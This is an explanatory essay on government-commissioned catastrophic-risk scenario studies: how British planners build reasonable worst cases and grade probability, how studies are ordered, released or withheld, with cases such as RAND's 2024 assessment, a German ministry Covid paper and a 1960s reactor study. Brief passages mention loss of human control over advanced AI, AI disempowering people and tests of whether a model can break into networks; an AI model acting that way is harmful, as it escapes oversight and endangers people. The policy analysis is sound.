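# Government-commissioned studies of catastrophic risk: how they are ordered, withheld and received

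## What a catastrophic-risk scenario study is

A catastrophic-risk scenario study is a reasoned account of how a possible disaster could unfold and what would follow, written to support planning, not to predict. Governments have ordered such studies on nuclear accidents, pandemics, abrupt climate change, ecosystem collapse and, more recently, the loss of human control over advanced AI. The writers may be civil servants, intelligence analysts, or consultants and academics under contract. Some studies reach the public in full, some in shortened form and some not at all. When one comes out, newspapers may wrongly present it as what the government secretly expects, and critics may wrongly dismiss it as fiction.

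### Scenarios and their neighbours

A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is, in a way that people can check against later events. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of an influenza pandemic within ten years, and makes similar estimates for a hundred other questions, anyone can eventually check whether about three in ten of the events given a 30% chance occurred. A scenario in which a new virus arrives in November and schools close by January can't be checked this way, because a pandemic that began in March would not refute it. The scenario's value depends on whether the school-closure plan written because of it works.

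Officials insist that a scenario is not a forecast. The Cabinet Office's *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario, 29 March 2020* (2020), from the department that coordinates British emergency planning, comes with a warning not to read it as "a forecast of what is most likely to happen". But British planners attach a likelihood to nearly every scenario, and a likelihood is a forecast. Disputing that likelihood is different from disputing the events the scenario describes.

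An intelligence estimate is analysts' judgement of what is true or likely when the information is incomplete or contradictory. It usually gives the most probable answer, whereas a scenario study may deliberately describe an unlikely case. A document can combine the two. The UK government's *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security* (2026) assesses a bad case and grades its judgements the way intelligence analysts do.

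A risk register is a list of dangers that estimates the likelihood and impact of each and usually names the body responsible for it. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. Each entry is based on a short scenario, so the register is in effect a collection of small, scored scenario studies.

In an emergency exercise, people act out their response to a scenario to expose gaps in their plans, and the findings describe how they coped. Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise Britain has held, brought together national departments, the devolved governments and local responders over three main days, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). A technical test measures what a real object or system does under set conditions, such as whether a containment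 vessel holds at a given pressure or whether an AI model can break into a practice computer network. The result can inform a scenario, but it doesn't show what would follow if the vessel burst.

### From nuclear war to oil prices to government

The scenario method began in the 1950s, when Herman Kahn wanted to think about a war with hydrogen bombs. Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Nobody had fought such a war, so he had no data to extrapolate from. Instead, he wrote out possible sequences of moves and called them scenarios, a word he borrowed from the film industry. Some readers found the practice ghoulish, but Kahn argued that detail makes people face questions that abstractions let them skip.

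Shell took the technique into business. In the early 1970s, a planning team under Pierre Wack gave the oil company's managers several scenarios for the oil market, including one in which the producing countries held back supply and the price jumped. The embargo of October 1973 made the team famous. Wack cared more about changing managers' assumptions than about having predicted the embargo, so the team always presented more than one scenario. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario work in the 1980s, later co-wrote the Pentagon's 2003 study of abrupt climate change.

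Britain made scenarios a routine part of government. The government produced its first National Risk Assessment in 2005, added a public register in 2008 and merged its domestic and security assessments in 2019, according to the *Module 1 report* of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the public investigation into the country's handling of the pandemic. British planners mostly wrote one scenario for each risk, rather than several as Shell did.

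### How British planners build a reasonable worst case

That one scenario is the reasonable worst case, the most severe version of a risk that planners judge plausible enough to prepare for. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that planners exclude highly unlikely extremes when choosing it. The official method paper for 2019, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released as evidence, shows how departments made that choice.

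Officials began by choosing the risks. Every department keeps its own long register, and an entry moved up to the national assessment only if it passed four filters. It had to amount to a civil emergency in law or seriously threaten national security. There had to be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the coming year or, for an attack, evidence that somebody had the intent and the means and that the country was vulnerable. (The paper's percentage for 1 in 100,000 is wrong by a factor of a hundred; the correct figure is 0.001%.) It had to do enough harm to stretch central government. Finally, it had to differ enough from the other entries, because officials preferred a single generic scenario to several with very similar consequences, a preference that did a good deal of damage later.

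Next, the department responsible for the risk drafted a scenario that had to be challenging yet plausible and based on intelligence, data or historical precedent. It could consult its chief scientific adviser, the intelligence agencies, industry and academics. Ten expert groups, covering subjects from cyber security to behavioural science, independently reviewed the drafts for risks that affected most of government. Every department was asked for a worst case so that the risks could be compared, because comparing the mildest plausible flood with the deadliest plausible epidemic would give a misleading ranking.

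They agreed the scenario before anyone scored it. Departments rated each kind of harm, such as deaths, evacuations or lost power, from zero to five, and the Cabinet Office combined the ratings. The 2026 register scores impact from one to five across seven dimensions, from human welfare to the international order. It divides likelihood into five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Likelihood is assessed over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two for malicious threats, which change faster. A risk's position on a grid of impact and likelihood helps determine whether it needs its own plan or whether general preparations will do. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen, the "disease X" of the 2026 guide, scores five for impact and four for likelihood.

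A likelihood score can refer to any event of a given type or only to the reasonable worst case. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his first-day briefing put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% in any given year, or about 14% over five years, and the deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000. These two figures should not be multiplied, because the 3% covered any influenza pandemic and not just the worst plausible one. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) instead estimates how likely the worst case itself is within five years, which is the right likelihood to use with the death toll.

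The planning assumptions come last. They are the quantities that responders should be ready to handle. Many disasters share consequences, so a plan for mass casualties or a long power cut can serve whatever the cause. The assumptions can also be specific to one emergency. *Science and policy in extremis* (Birch, 2021) reconstructs the assumptions that SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, adapted from influenza planning in early 2020: 80% of the population infected over about nine weeks, half showing symptoms, 1% of the infected dying, and about 520,000 excess deaths within three months.

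### Words for probability and words for confidence

"Likely" means different things to different readers, so British intelligence analysts use a fixed seven-band scale called the probability yardstick. The ecosystem assessment sets out the bands.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 and up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
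| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more, but below 100% |

The fourth band, "realistic possibility", is easy to misread because it means close to even odds on the yardstick but might mean one chance in ten in ordinary English. The bottom band, "remote chance", is too broad to separate very different risks. Three of the risk register's five likelihood bands lie entirely inside it, so 1 in 25 and 1 in 100,000 get the same label, and much of the argument about catastrophes is over which of those is closer to the truth.

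Analysts separately rate their confidence, meaning how well founded they think a judgement is, as high, moderate or low. The UK government explains that confidence ratings on forward-looking judgements show how susceptible those judgements are to change. Someone about to toss an ordinary coin can give a 50% chance of heads with high confidence, because nothing they could learn beforehand would change the figure much. An analyst with one doubtful source on a foreign leader's plans might also say 50%, but a single new report could change that to 10% or 90%. Readers should treat these two judgements quite differently, even though the probability is the same.

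A research note from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, reports that the distinction between probability and confidence is unclear in practice, because the factors that matter for one matter equally for the other, and that American agencies define the levels differently. The criticism is partly right, since thin evidence ought to affect the probability as well as the confidence. Still, a separate confidence rating gives whoever ordered the study some indication of whether more research would be worth paying for, which the probability alone does not. A 5% probability is a reason to start preparing if it is well founded, but if it is shaky, it might be a reason to find out more first, or to do both at once.

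### Plausible at every step, improbable overall

Suppose a study describes a food crisis in five steps: drought ruins the harvest in two big exporting regions, the exporters ban grain sales, prices double, riots bring down a government, and a neighbour sends troops. The drought is 60% likely, and each later step is 60% likely if the one before it happens. Each step looks plausible on its own, but multiplying the probabilities gives a 36% chance of the first two steps, about 22% of the first three, about 13% of the first four, and about 8% of all five.

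Readers rarely do this multiplication, and added detail, such as a cause, makes a scenario more convincing to them even though it makes the scenario less probable. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a break would follow. The second group gave higher odds, although the first group's estimate should have included every case in which an invasion led to a break.

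However, this arithmetic supports sceptics less than it seems to, because 8% is the chance of only that particular route to war. If there were four separate routes to the same war, each as likely and no two able to happen together, the chance of the war would be about 31%. Showing that a scenario is improbable therefore doesn't show that the danger is improbable. Even 8% is not small for a catastrophe, since over five years it would fall in the second-highest likelihood band of the British register.

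Deciding whether to spend money on an improbable disaster takes a further calculation. If a disaster has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100 billion pounds, the expected loss, meaning the loss multiplied by its probability, is 1 billion. A programme that cost 200 million and halved the damage would cut the expected loss by 500 million. The government would be 300 million better off on average, even though in 99 cases out of 100 the disaster never happens and the spending looks wasted. The programme would break even at a probability of 0.4%. This threshold is useful because planners who can't tell 1% from 2% may still be able to say with some assurance that the chance is above 0.4%.

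The same calculation can be abused, because anyone who imagines a large enough loss can justify almost any budget. It is only as good as the evidence for its inputs. It also doesn't settle which disasters to prepare for when there are twenty, each with a 1% chance, and money for only five. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the British method in 2021, advised the government not to let likelihood be the main driver of priorities because it is so hard to assess, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry agreed. This advice is a sound corrective to ignoring rare events, but taken literally it would leave planners without a way to rank them, so they still need some rough estimate of likelihood.

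### The trouble with one vivid scenario

The main objection to the method is that a single well-drawn scenario leads planners to prepare only for that scenario. British officials knew of this objection long before Covid-19. Dame Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the response to swine flu recorded unease that people would read the reasonable worst case as a prediction. At Cabinet Office workshops in July 2014, whose results appear in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Annex A* (2024), participants praised the approach as simple, easy to explain to ministers and good for building consensus. They also listed weaknesses, including "tunnel vision" and neglect of emergencies that coincide or trigger one another, and pointed out that "reasonable" is a matter of judgement. Their suggestions included using a range of scenarios.

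The Covid-19 pandemic showed the danger of narrowing the range of scenarios. From 2014 to 2019 the national assessments held two scenarios for human infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic, with 820,000 deaths in the 2019 version. The other was a new infectious disease modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, with 200 deaths. Neither covered a pandemic caused by a virus other than influenza. Officials had assumed that influenza could represent all pandemics, which is the same reasoning used to filter out similar entries. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry called the missing scenario a fundamental error. It rejected the excuse that nobody could have foreseen such a pandemic, since SARS and the related disease MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do.

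It found a second fault in how planners wrote the influenza scenario. The scenario described the deaths from an epidemic that the government did little to stop, and planners came to treat those deaths as a given. They prepared to cope with mass illness and gave little thought to preventing it.

Birch objects to something more basic, the principle that a country ready for the worst case is ready for anything milder. SAGE's assumptions in early 2020 were bleak in some respects and hopeful in others. It expected each infected person to infect 2.4 others on average, when published estimates already ran from 2.7 to above 4.7, and it expected surveillance to give 9 to 11 weeks' notice of the peak. It also tacitly ruled out a vaccine arriving in time. On those premises, early, aggressive suppression looked like a mistake that would only postpone a worse wave to the autumn, and SAGE advised against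 it until the middle of March. Birch argues that the worst case, besides being incomplete, steered advisers away from urgently needed action.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that no government can plan for everything, that the system aimed to build capabilities it could adapt quickly, and that her staff did not realistically have the capacity for many pandemic scenarios. Participants in the 2014 workshops had raised similar worries that more scenarios would take more work, might make priorities less clear for local planners, and in some cases would be based on little except expert opinion. These are good reasons not to keep adding scenarios indefinitely, but much weaker reasons not to add one for a pandemic of something other than influenza.

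The United Kingdom has been slow to move beyond a single worst case for each risk. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a range of scenarios for each risk in September 2021, and the pandemic scenario in the 2022 assessment was more generic than before. In July 2024 the Inquiry recommended that all four governments of the United Kingdom move away from single reasonable worst cases. The UK government (2025) replied with a programme for outside experts to challenge the assessments, a review of the existing method, and a pilot of a different one with the Academy. By July 2026 pandemic planning covered five routes of transmission, but the Cabinet Office was still reviewing whether to "consider multiple risk-scenarios" and expected to apply what it learned from 2027. The register it published that month still gives each risk one reasonable worst case.

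## What it means for a government to commission one

A government commissions a study when one of its offices, its legislature or an official asks somebody to write it and sets the question. The government usually pays for the work. Commissioning a study does not oblige the government to publish it, agree with it or act on it, and news reports often wrongly assume that a government that has done one of these things has also done another.

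### Four ways to order a study

| Route | Who sets the question | Who picks the authors | Who reviews the draft | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract from a planning office | The office, sometimes after bargaining with the contractor | The contractor | The contractor's reviewers, then the client | Usually the client |
| Request from a security council to its analysts | The council or its staff | Managers in the agencies | Senior analysts and other departments | Ministers and senior officials |
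| Duty laid down by statute | The legislature | The department that the law names, which may hire a contractor | The department | The department, unless the law requires publication |
| Request to an advisory council or auditor | Ministers for a council; legislators or the auditor for an audit | The council or auditor | Its own members or staff, with comments from the departments concerned | Often the council or auditor |

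Planning offices hire contractors when they lack the staff for a subject or want an outsider's view. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment bought its 2003 climate scenario this way, and the State Department bought a report on advanced AI from the firm Gladstone AI. A contractor that has long worked with an agency has some say over the question it studies. RAND runs a research centre for the US Department of Homeland Security, and the two must agree on each task, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024).

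The second route is the hardest to see from outside. Lieutenant General Richard Nugee, who wrote a report on climate change for Britain's Ministry of Defence, described it to MPs in the Environmental Audit Committee's *National security assessment and COP-17* (2026). As he understood it, the National Security Council asks for information on a subject and somebody then commissions a report, in this case an assessment of ecosystem collapse written by the intelligence agencies. He stressed that he was only assuming the assessment had begun that way. If a general who works with the ministry has to guess who asked for a document, the public has little chance of knowing. Leaders' offices can also make such requests openly, as the White House did in 2026 when it asked for a report on the risks of AI.

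When a statute requires a study, the department has to produce it whether or not it cares about the subject. An advisory council's members are already in place, so ministers can't pick new authors to suit each question. SAGE was such a council in Britain in early 2020, and a Bundestag paper describes a similar council of Covid-19 experts advising Germany's federal government. Auditors are more independent still. The US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, sends its drafts to the agencies concerned for comment but doesn't need their permission to publish.

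The routes often combine. In the RAND case below, Congress passed a law that bound a department, and the department hired a contractor, so three bodies helped shape the study's question.

### Paying, publishing, accepting, acting

Nugee's own report shows that these four things don't always occur together. The Ministry of Defence paid for it by giving a serving general the time to write 120 pages. It never published the full report, but it released a much shorter version, which Nugee calls accurate and which, he told the Environmental Audit Committee, has led to action. The ministry's failure to publish the full report therefore doesn't show that it lacked interest.

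Publication is even weaker evidence that a government accepts a study's findings. Departments publish consultants' work because a contract or a law requires it, or because it has already leaked. The exceptions include the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports, which governments approve line by line and so can't easily disown later, and Britain's National Risk Register, which is entirely the government's own document. For most commissioned work, the evidence of acceptance is a statement in the government's own name, such as a formal response that addresses each recommendation in turn.

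A government can accept a study's finding and budget nothing for it, which is probably the most common outcome. It can also act on a report it only half believes, because the measure is cheap or was already planned. It is therefore hard to prove that any study changed anything, since a policy that resembles a recommendation may have had another origin.

### "They commissioned it, so they believe it"

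The argument that a department must believe whatever it has commissioned sounds natural, but it needs four premises:

1. The department ordered this study.
2. Departments order studies only of events they already think likely.
3. The study finds that the event is likely.
4. The department agrees with its authors.

All four can fail, the first more often than one might expect. A paper can carry a ministry's letterhead without having been commissioned. In May 2020 an employee of the German interior ministry circulated a paper, on ministry letterhead, that called the Covid-19 pandemic a global false alarm. The Bundesministerium des Innern (2020) announced that the employee was spreading a private opinion and had written the paper without a commission and outside the responsibilities of the post. The website NewsPunch nevertheless presented it as a leaked German government document, a claim that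 Science Feedback's *German ministry employee makes unsupported claim* corrected.

The second premise is wrong about why people pay for information. In the previous section's example, a programme costing 200 million pounds breaks even if the probability of disaster is 0.4% and leaves the government 300 million better off if it is 1%. Suppose officials think the probability is almost certainly 0.05%, far too low to justify the programme, but allow a one in a hundred chance that it is really 1%. Their overall estimate is then about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. A reliable study that would reveal the true figure has a one in a hundred chance of leading them to a programme with a net benefit of 300 million, so it is worth 3 million on average. It would be well worth buying for half a million, even though officials think the disaster is very unlikely. Real studies are less reliable, which lowers their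 value, but a study could be a good deal less reliable than this one and still be worth the price.

The third premise confuses a scenario with a forecast. A study of a worst case may not estimate how likely it is, or may describe it as improbable. Disclaimers are meant to keep readers from assuming the fourth premise, although a standard disclaimer is weak evidence too. Lawyers add the same sentence whether the department likes the report or regrets it, so it shows only that the department has kept its freedom to disagree.

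A commission shows at least that someone with authority over public money or staff time thought the question worth answering. How much that reveals depends on who ordered the study, how they ordered it and what it cost. A small contract from an office whose job is to think about remote possibilities reveals very little, but a request from a head of government to the intelligence agencies reveals more. A department that orders a third study after two alarming ones is either worried or trying to delay a decision.

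Once a department has received a study, it can still say that it disagreed, but it can no longer say that nobody had raised the danger. Holding a government to the fact that it was warned seems to me more useful than holding it to what its officials privately believed, which we would have to guess.

### RAND's assessment of global catastrophes

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The law, as codified in the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. It required the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to coordinate an assessment of these risks with many other departments. They had to report to four congressional committees within a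 year and must report again every ten years. An earlier version of the bill, described in *Senate Report 117-254*, would have given the job to a new interagency committee.

This doesn't show that the department was worried, because it had no choice. It is also weak evidence that Congress was worried. The act passed as a small part of the annual defence bill, which runs to thousands of pages, and few members can have voted for that bill because of risks such as supervolcanoes.

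The department and FEMA assigned the analysis to RAND's research centre. The law included "emerging technologies" among its examples without naming AI, but the request to RAND did name it. Willis and colleagues covered synthetic biology, the other technology they considered, under pandemics. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the result in late October 2024, about ten months after the department's report to Congress was due.

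The study was a literature review. The team ran structured keyword searches of research databases, read only unclassified and non-sensitive work, and asked the same questions about each of six risks. They considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, damage to economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. They included the last three because an event that killed relatively few people could still stop organised society from functioning.

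| Risk | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | One super-eruption in about 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, weaker on timing and global effects |
| Asteroid or comet | A 3 km object about every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less predictable |
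| Severe climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
| Severe pandemic | Natural pandemics becoming more frequent; no single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, thin for laboratory accidents and engineered germs |
| AI | Deeply uncertain; no figure | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues found that AI makes other catastrophic risks worse, including nuclear war and pandemics, and that it could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure or leave people disempowered. They judged that the risk appears to be growing but could not say by how much. Their options for reducing it included pausing development until safety protocols exist and keeping the ability to roll systems back. Under response and recovery they entered "not applicable", because the ways an AI catastrophe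 might unfold were too uncertain. That looks like a mistake. A British planner would say that a plan for a long power cut works whatever caused it, and RAND itself listed infrastructure failure among the possible effects of AI.

The team gave two reasons for not centring the report on probabilities. They thought the evidence was too sparse, because AI is new, supereruptions are rare and some climate processes are poorly understood, and they doubted that structured polling of experts would help much with risks as new as AI. They also thought the six risks arise from such different processes that ranking them by probability would hide more than it revealed. They preferred to trace how each disaster could come about, which shows where somebody could intervene.

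The first reason is convincing for AI in 2024. The second is a fair warning against league tables, but it leaves Congress with a budget to divide and no way to divide it. When estimates of nuclear war run from negligible to above 80%, a reader learns mainly that the experts disagree, and would still have liked to know which estimates RAND found least bad. (Readers who follow up the chapter on uncertainty should also know that it uses "aleatory" for what research can reduce and "epistemic" for what nobody can know, which is close to the reverse of normal usage.)

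The report carries a disclaimer that its results "do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy". Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, nonetheless described it as "a new U.S. government assessment" that the department had published. This is partly right, because the law required the government to make an assessment and this was the analysis it obtained. But a reader would naturally think the department had judged AI's dangers to be deeply uncertain, which it had not said. The study also met only part of the law's requirements, because FEMA had to add a strategy for catastrophes to its plans and test it in an exercise.

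### The German interior ministry's paper of March 2020

A German case raises the possibility that a ministry might order scenarios to justify what it already plans to do. On 19 March 2020 Markus Kerber, a state secretary at the interior ministry, e-mailed the head of the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, and several professors. Club der klaren Worte's *The file*, on a website that campaigned against the Covid-19 restrictions, quotes the e-mail at length in translation. Kerber wanted a model of the burden on the health system so that the ministry could "get ahead of the situation". He wrote that the model had to be plausible but not epidemiologically perfect. He proposed a starting model from the economic institute RWI, asked for scenarios that might include a base, best and worst case, and insisted on confidentiality.

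The group delivered three days later. The paper, *How to get Covid-19 under control*, compared three courses the epidemic might take:

| Scenario | People infected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 70% of the population | About 1.2 million |
| Slower spread, under restrictions lasting seven months | 20% of the population | About 220,000 |
| "Hammer and dance": strict limits for about two months, then testing and isolation | About 1 million people | About 12,000 |

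The abridged English translation in Bastasin (2020), in *Covid-19*, gives enough detail to reconstruct the arithmetic. The paper assumed that 1.2% of infected people would die with good hospital care and 2% if hospitals had to turn patients away. Seventy per cent of Germany's 83 million people is about 58 million, and 2% of that is close to 1.2 million. With good care for everyone, the toll would have been about 700,000, so some 460,000 of the deaths in the headline figure came from the assumption that hospitals would be overwhelmed. The 1.2% rate was about double the 0.56% that the Robert Koch Institute was using in a moderate scenario. But it was below the paper's own estimate of 1.8%, based on South Korean data adjusted for Europe's older population, which suggests that the paper did not always use the most frightening number.

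The most damaging passage, on communication, proposed spelling out what mass infection would mean in order to achieve a "shock effect". Some of its examples were about children. In *Strategiepapier des Bundesministeriums des Innern, für Bau und Heimat*, Schulz, Cotar and colleagues (2020), MPs from the far-right AfD, asked whether the government considered fear a suitable tool for making people aware of a danger. In February 2021 Welt am Sonntag (2021) reported on about 200 pages of e-mails between the ministry and the researchers. The newspaper accused the ministry of setting out to enlist scientists for a political purpose, and the scientists of willingly complying.

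The German government twice answered questions in parliament about the interior ministry's coronavirus paper. In its first reply, *Strategiepapier des Bundesministeriums des Innern, für Bau und Heimat* (2020), it said that outside scientists had produced the scenarios without regard to how probable each one was, and that the ministry had only coordinated and edited the work. In its second, *Internes Corona-Papier des Bundesministeriums des Innern, für Bau und Heimat* (March 2021), it added that the scientists had worked unpaid at the ministry's suggestion, that nobody had set them targets or influenced their work at any time, and that the worst case was included to help prevent it. It also said that it had neither approved the paper nor adopted it as its own, and that the paper was one of many contributions to a debate.

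Some of this is right. Someone who wanted only a frightening answer would not have invited a best case, and the paper included one, with a hundredth as many deaths as the worst case. The paper also came too late to cause the first national restrictions. The federal and state governments agreed on those on 16 March, three days before Kerber wrote to the scientists, and added a ban on most gatherings of more than two people on 22 March, the day the ministry received the paper.

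The claim of no influence at any time is much harder to accept. On 21 March a ministry official sent the group a proposed outline, which already had a summary saying that the situation was dangerous, that measures could still avert the worst case and that people must reduce their contacts further. The modellers had sent Kerber results the evening before, so the outline may only have organised their findings. Still, by the government's own account, the ministry wrote the summary, the part busy people read. I think the ministry was most likely already convinced of the danger, asked sympathetic experts to help describe it, and then shaped how they presented their answer. The published e-mails do not show the ministry dictating a death toll, but the Robert Koch Institute blacked out many pages of the file.

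The way the paper became public made its status less clear. It carried no letterhead or authors' names, and the ministry had marked it for official use only. Websites published it at the beginning of April 2020, and the ministry then lifted the marking, sent it to a parliamentary committee and later put it on its own website. That month Bastasin introduced it to Italian readers as the analysis behind the German government's agenda. Bastasin explained that academics had written it, but listed among its points that "the German Government admits" having underestimated the crisis at first. That statement came from the academics, and the government later said it had never adopted their paper.

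The government's denial also has a weakness, because on 23 March Kerber told the group that its paper had been very well received and would go to the crisis cabinet. A paper can influence ministers without being adopted, and in an emergency this is probably how most papers influence them.

### Voting against a study of nuclear war

In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand asked the UN General Assembly to set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, a subject the UN had last studied in the 1980s. The assembly's disarmament committee approved the proposal on 1 November by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion*. The full assembly approved it on 24 December by 136 to 3, with 29 abstentions, according to the voting record of the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024).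 France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it both times. China was the only nuclear-armed state in favour. The United States abstained in the committee and did not vote in December.

Britain's Foreign Office argued that the "devastating consequences" of nuclear war are already well known and need no new study, according to The Guardian's *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel*. According to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, France and Britain reportedly also tried to persuade other NATO members to vote against the panel. Nine NATO members, including Germany, Italy and Canada, nevertheless voted in favour in December.

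The British argument is sound for blast, heat and immediate radiation, which physicists have understood for decades, but weak for the effects that would kill people far from any explosion, such as a colder climate and failed harvests. Willis and colleagues likewise called the direct effects well understood and the indirect ones less predictable. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) argued that people deserve to know the consequences whether they support nuclear weapons or oppose them. This is a guess, but the three governments may also have expected campaigners to use the findings against their arsenals, which would explain why states with such different foreign policies voted together.

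The vote also shows that a government's opposition to a study does not prove that it doubts the danger. Britain said it opposed the study because everybody already knew how terrible the danger was. A government may refuse a study because it doubts the threat, thinks it already has the answer, or fears what others will do with the answer, and the refusal alone does not show which reason applies.

The panel has 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The UN secretary-general appointed them from candidates nominated by governments or found through a public call, so the states that voted for the study did not choose its authors directly. The members were announced on 18 July 2025, according to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN. That October the chair, Ana María Cetto, addressed the disarmament committee. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's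 disarmament office (UNODA), the members are to examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war from the first days to decades afterwards, and from a single locality to the whole planet. Their remit does not include how likely such a war is. The report is due in 2027, so at the end of 2026 the governments that voted for it have not yet had to decide whether to accept its findings.

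## What counts as suppressing a study

Someone with authority over a finished or nearly finished study suppresses it by deliberately keeping all or part of it from people with a fair claim to see it, for reasons that don't justify doing so. A critic who alleges suppression has to show that every part of this definition applies. The UN panel's report on nuclear war therefore can't be a case before it is written.

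Documents can settle most of this, but deciding whether the reason for withholding a study was good enough takes judgement. Two people may agree on every fact about a closed report and still disagree about whether the government suppressed it. It is clearer to call a study "withheld" when only the facts are established, and "suppressed" only when one is also ready to argue that the reason was not good enough.

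People who would bear the harm and could act on a warning, such as families living near a reactor, have the strongest claim to see a study. Legislators who have to vote on the subject also have a strong claim. Taxpayers have some claim to whatever they paid for, but even a modest reason for withholding it can outweigh that claim. People also need different kinds of access. A confidential briefing may be enough for a legislator, but it would not help a farmer decide what to plant.

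### Secret, slow, bad or merely unread

A lawfully classified study may or may not have been suppressed, because the law determines only whether an official was entitled to withhold it, not whether doing so was wise. Many classified studies contain information that should stay secret, such as the identity of a source. But officials can often remove the sensitive pages and release the rest, so the need to withhold one chapter is a poor reason to withhold the whole study.

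Clearance can be slow because a dozen departments each comment on a draft, without anybody having decided to hide anything. The delay becomes suppression if somebody who could end the process lets it continue because of what the study contains. For the first few months, an outsider can't tell which is happening.

Poor quality is also a good reason to reject a study, provided the commissioner can name the errors and would have rejected equally weak work with a more welcome conclusion.

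Finally, a public report that hardly anyone has read is neglected, not suppressed. Journalists confuse the two, as when newspapers wrongly described the Pentagon's 2003 climate study as secret.

### The forms it takes

| Form | Evidence needed | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to publish | Proof that the study was finished or nearly so, and a recorded refusal | Release would do real harm |
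| Delay | The dates of completion and release, and what changed in between | The authors were still correcting it |
| Abridgement | Both texts, or the word of someone who has read both | The cuts removed only repetition or sensitive detail |
| Release without notice | A cancelled launch, or a departure from the department's usual practice | The department never announces such reports |
| Denial that the study exists | The study, and a denial by someone who knew of it | The official who denied it had never heard of it |

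Delay is hard to prove because the government usually controls the evidence of when a study was finished. Abridgement is harder still to prove because outsiders normally have only the short text, as with Britain's assessment of ecosystem collapse. Release without notice is the weakest form of suppression, since people entitled to the study can read it once it is on a public website. It counts as suppression only if it kept them from finding the study when they needed it.

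Motives are seldom written down. A useful substitute is to ask whether the same commissioner published similar work when the results were more comfortable.

### The reactor study that came out worse

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of reactor accidents known as WASH-740. Congress had asked for it while considering the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the nuclear industry's liability. In the worst accident that Brookhaven National Laboratory considered, a reactor suddenly lost its coolant, and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed (Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The commission polled experts and put the probability at about one in a million per reactor per year, but conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

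Opponents of nuclear power constantly quoted the death toll. Dixy Lee Ray, a later chairman of the commission, called the study an "albatross around our necks". In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy told the commission to update the study. Reactors had grown since 1957 and held more radioactive material, so Brookhaven's new figures were worse. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives both sets of casualties and costs.

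| | 1957 study | 1964–65 update |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3,400 | 45,000 |
| Injuries | 43,000 | 100,000 |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion |
| Area | Restrictions on farming over up to 150,000 square miles | A disaster area the size of Pennsylvania, about 45,000 square miles |

The two areas measure different things, so they don't show that the disaster had shrunk. The comparison with Pennsylvania became the update's most quoted line, probably because readers could picture it.

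According to the anti-nuclear group WISE International, the Price-Anderson Act capped liability at $560 million, which was 8% of the property damage estimated in the 1957 study and about 3% of the damage estimated in the update. Congress extended the act in 1965, the year Brookhaven finished its calculations, so legislators had as strong a claim as anyone to the new figures.

The commission couldn't say how likely the accident was. It hired Planning Research Corporation, which concluded from very limited operating data that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors running, that could mean two a year. A second estimate, which mixed judgement with failure data, gave between one chance in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor per year. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 20 trillion. The commission's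 regulatory staff decided that the estimates were useless, and the commission published nothing.

This is the best defence of its decision, and it is partly convincing, because a death toll without a likelihood is easy to misread as a forecast. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the regulation of reactors, published the next big study in 1975, the summary said that earlier studies had "deliberately maximized" the consequences. But the Atomic Energy Commission had published the 1957 study, which had the same faults. The main difference was the size of the numbers. The commission could also have released the update with its objections attached.

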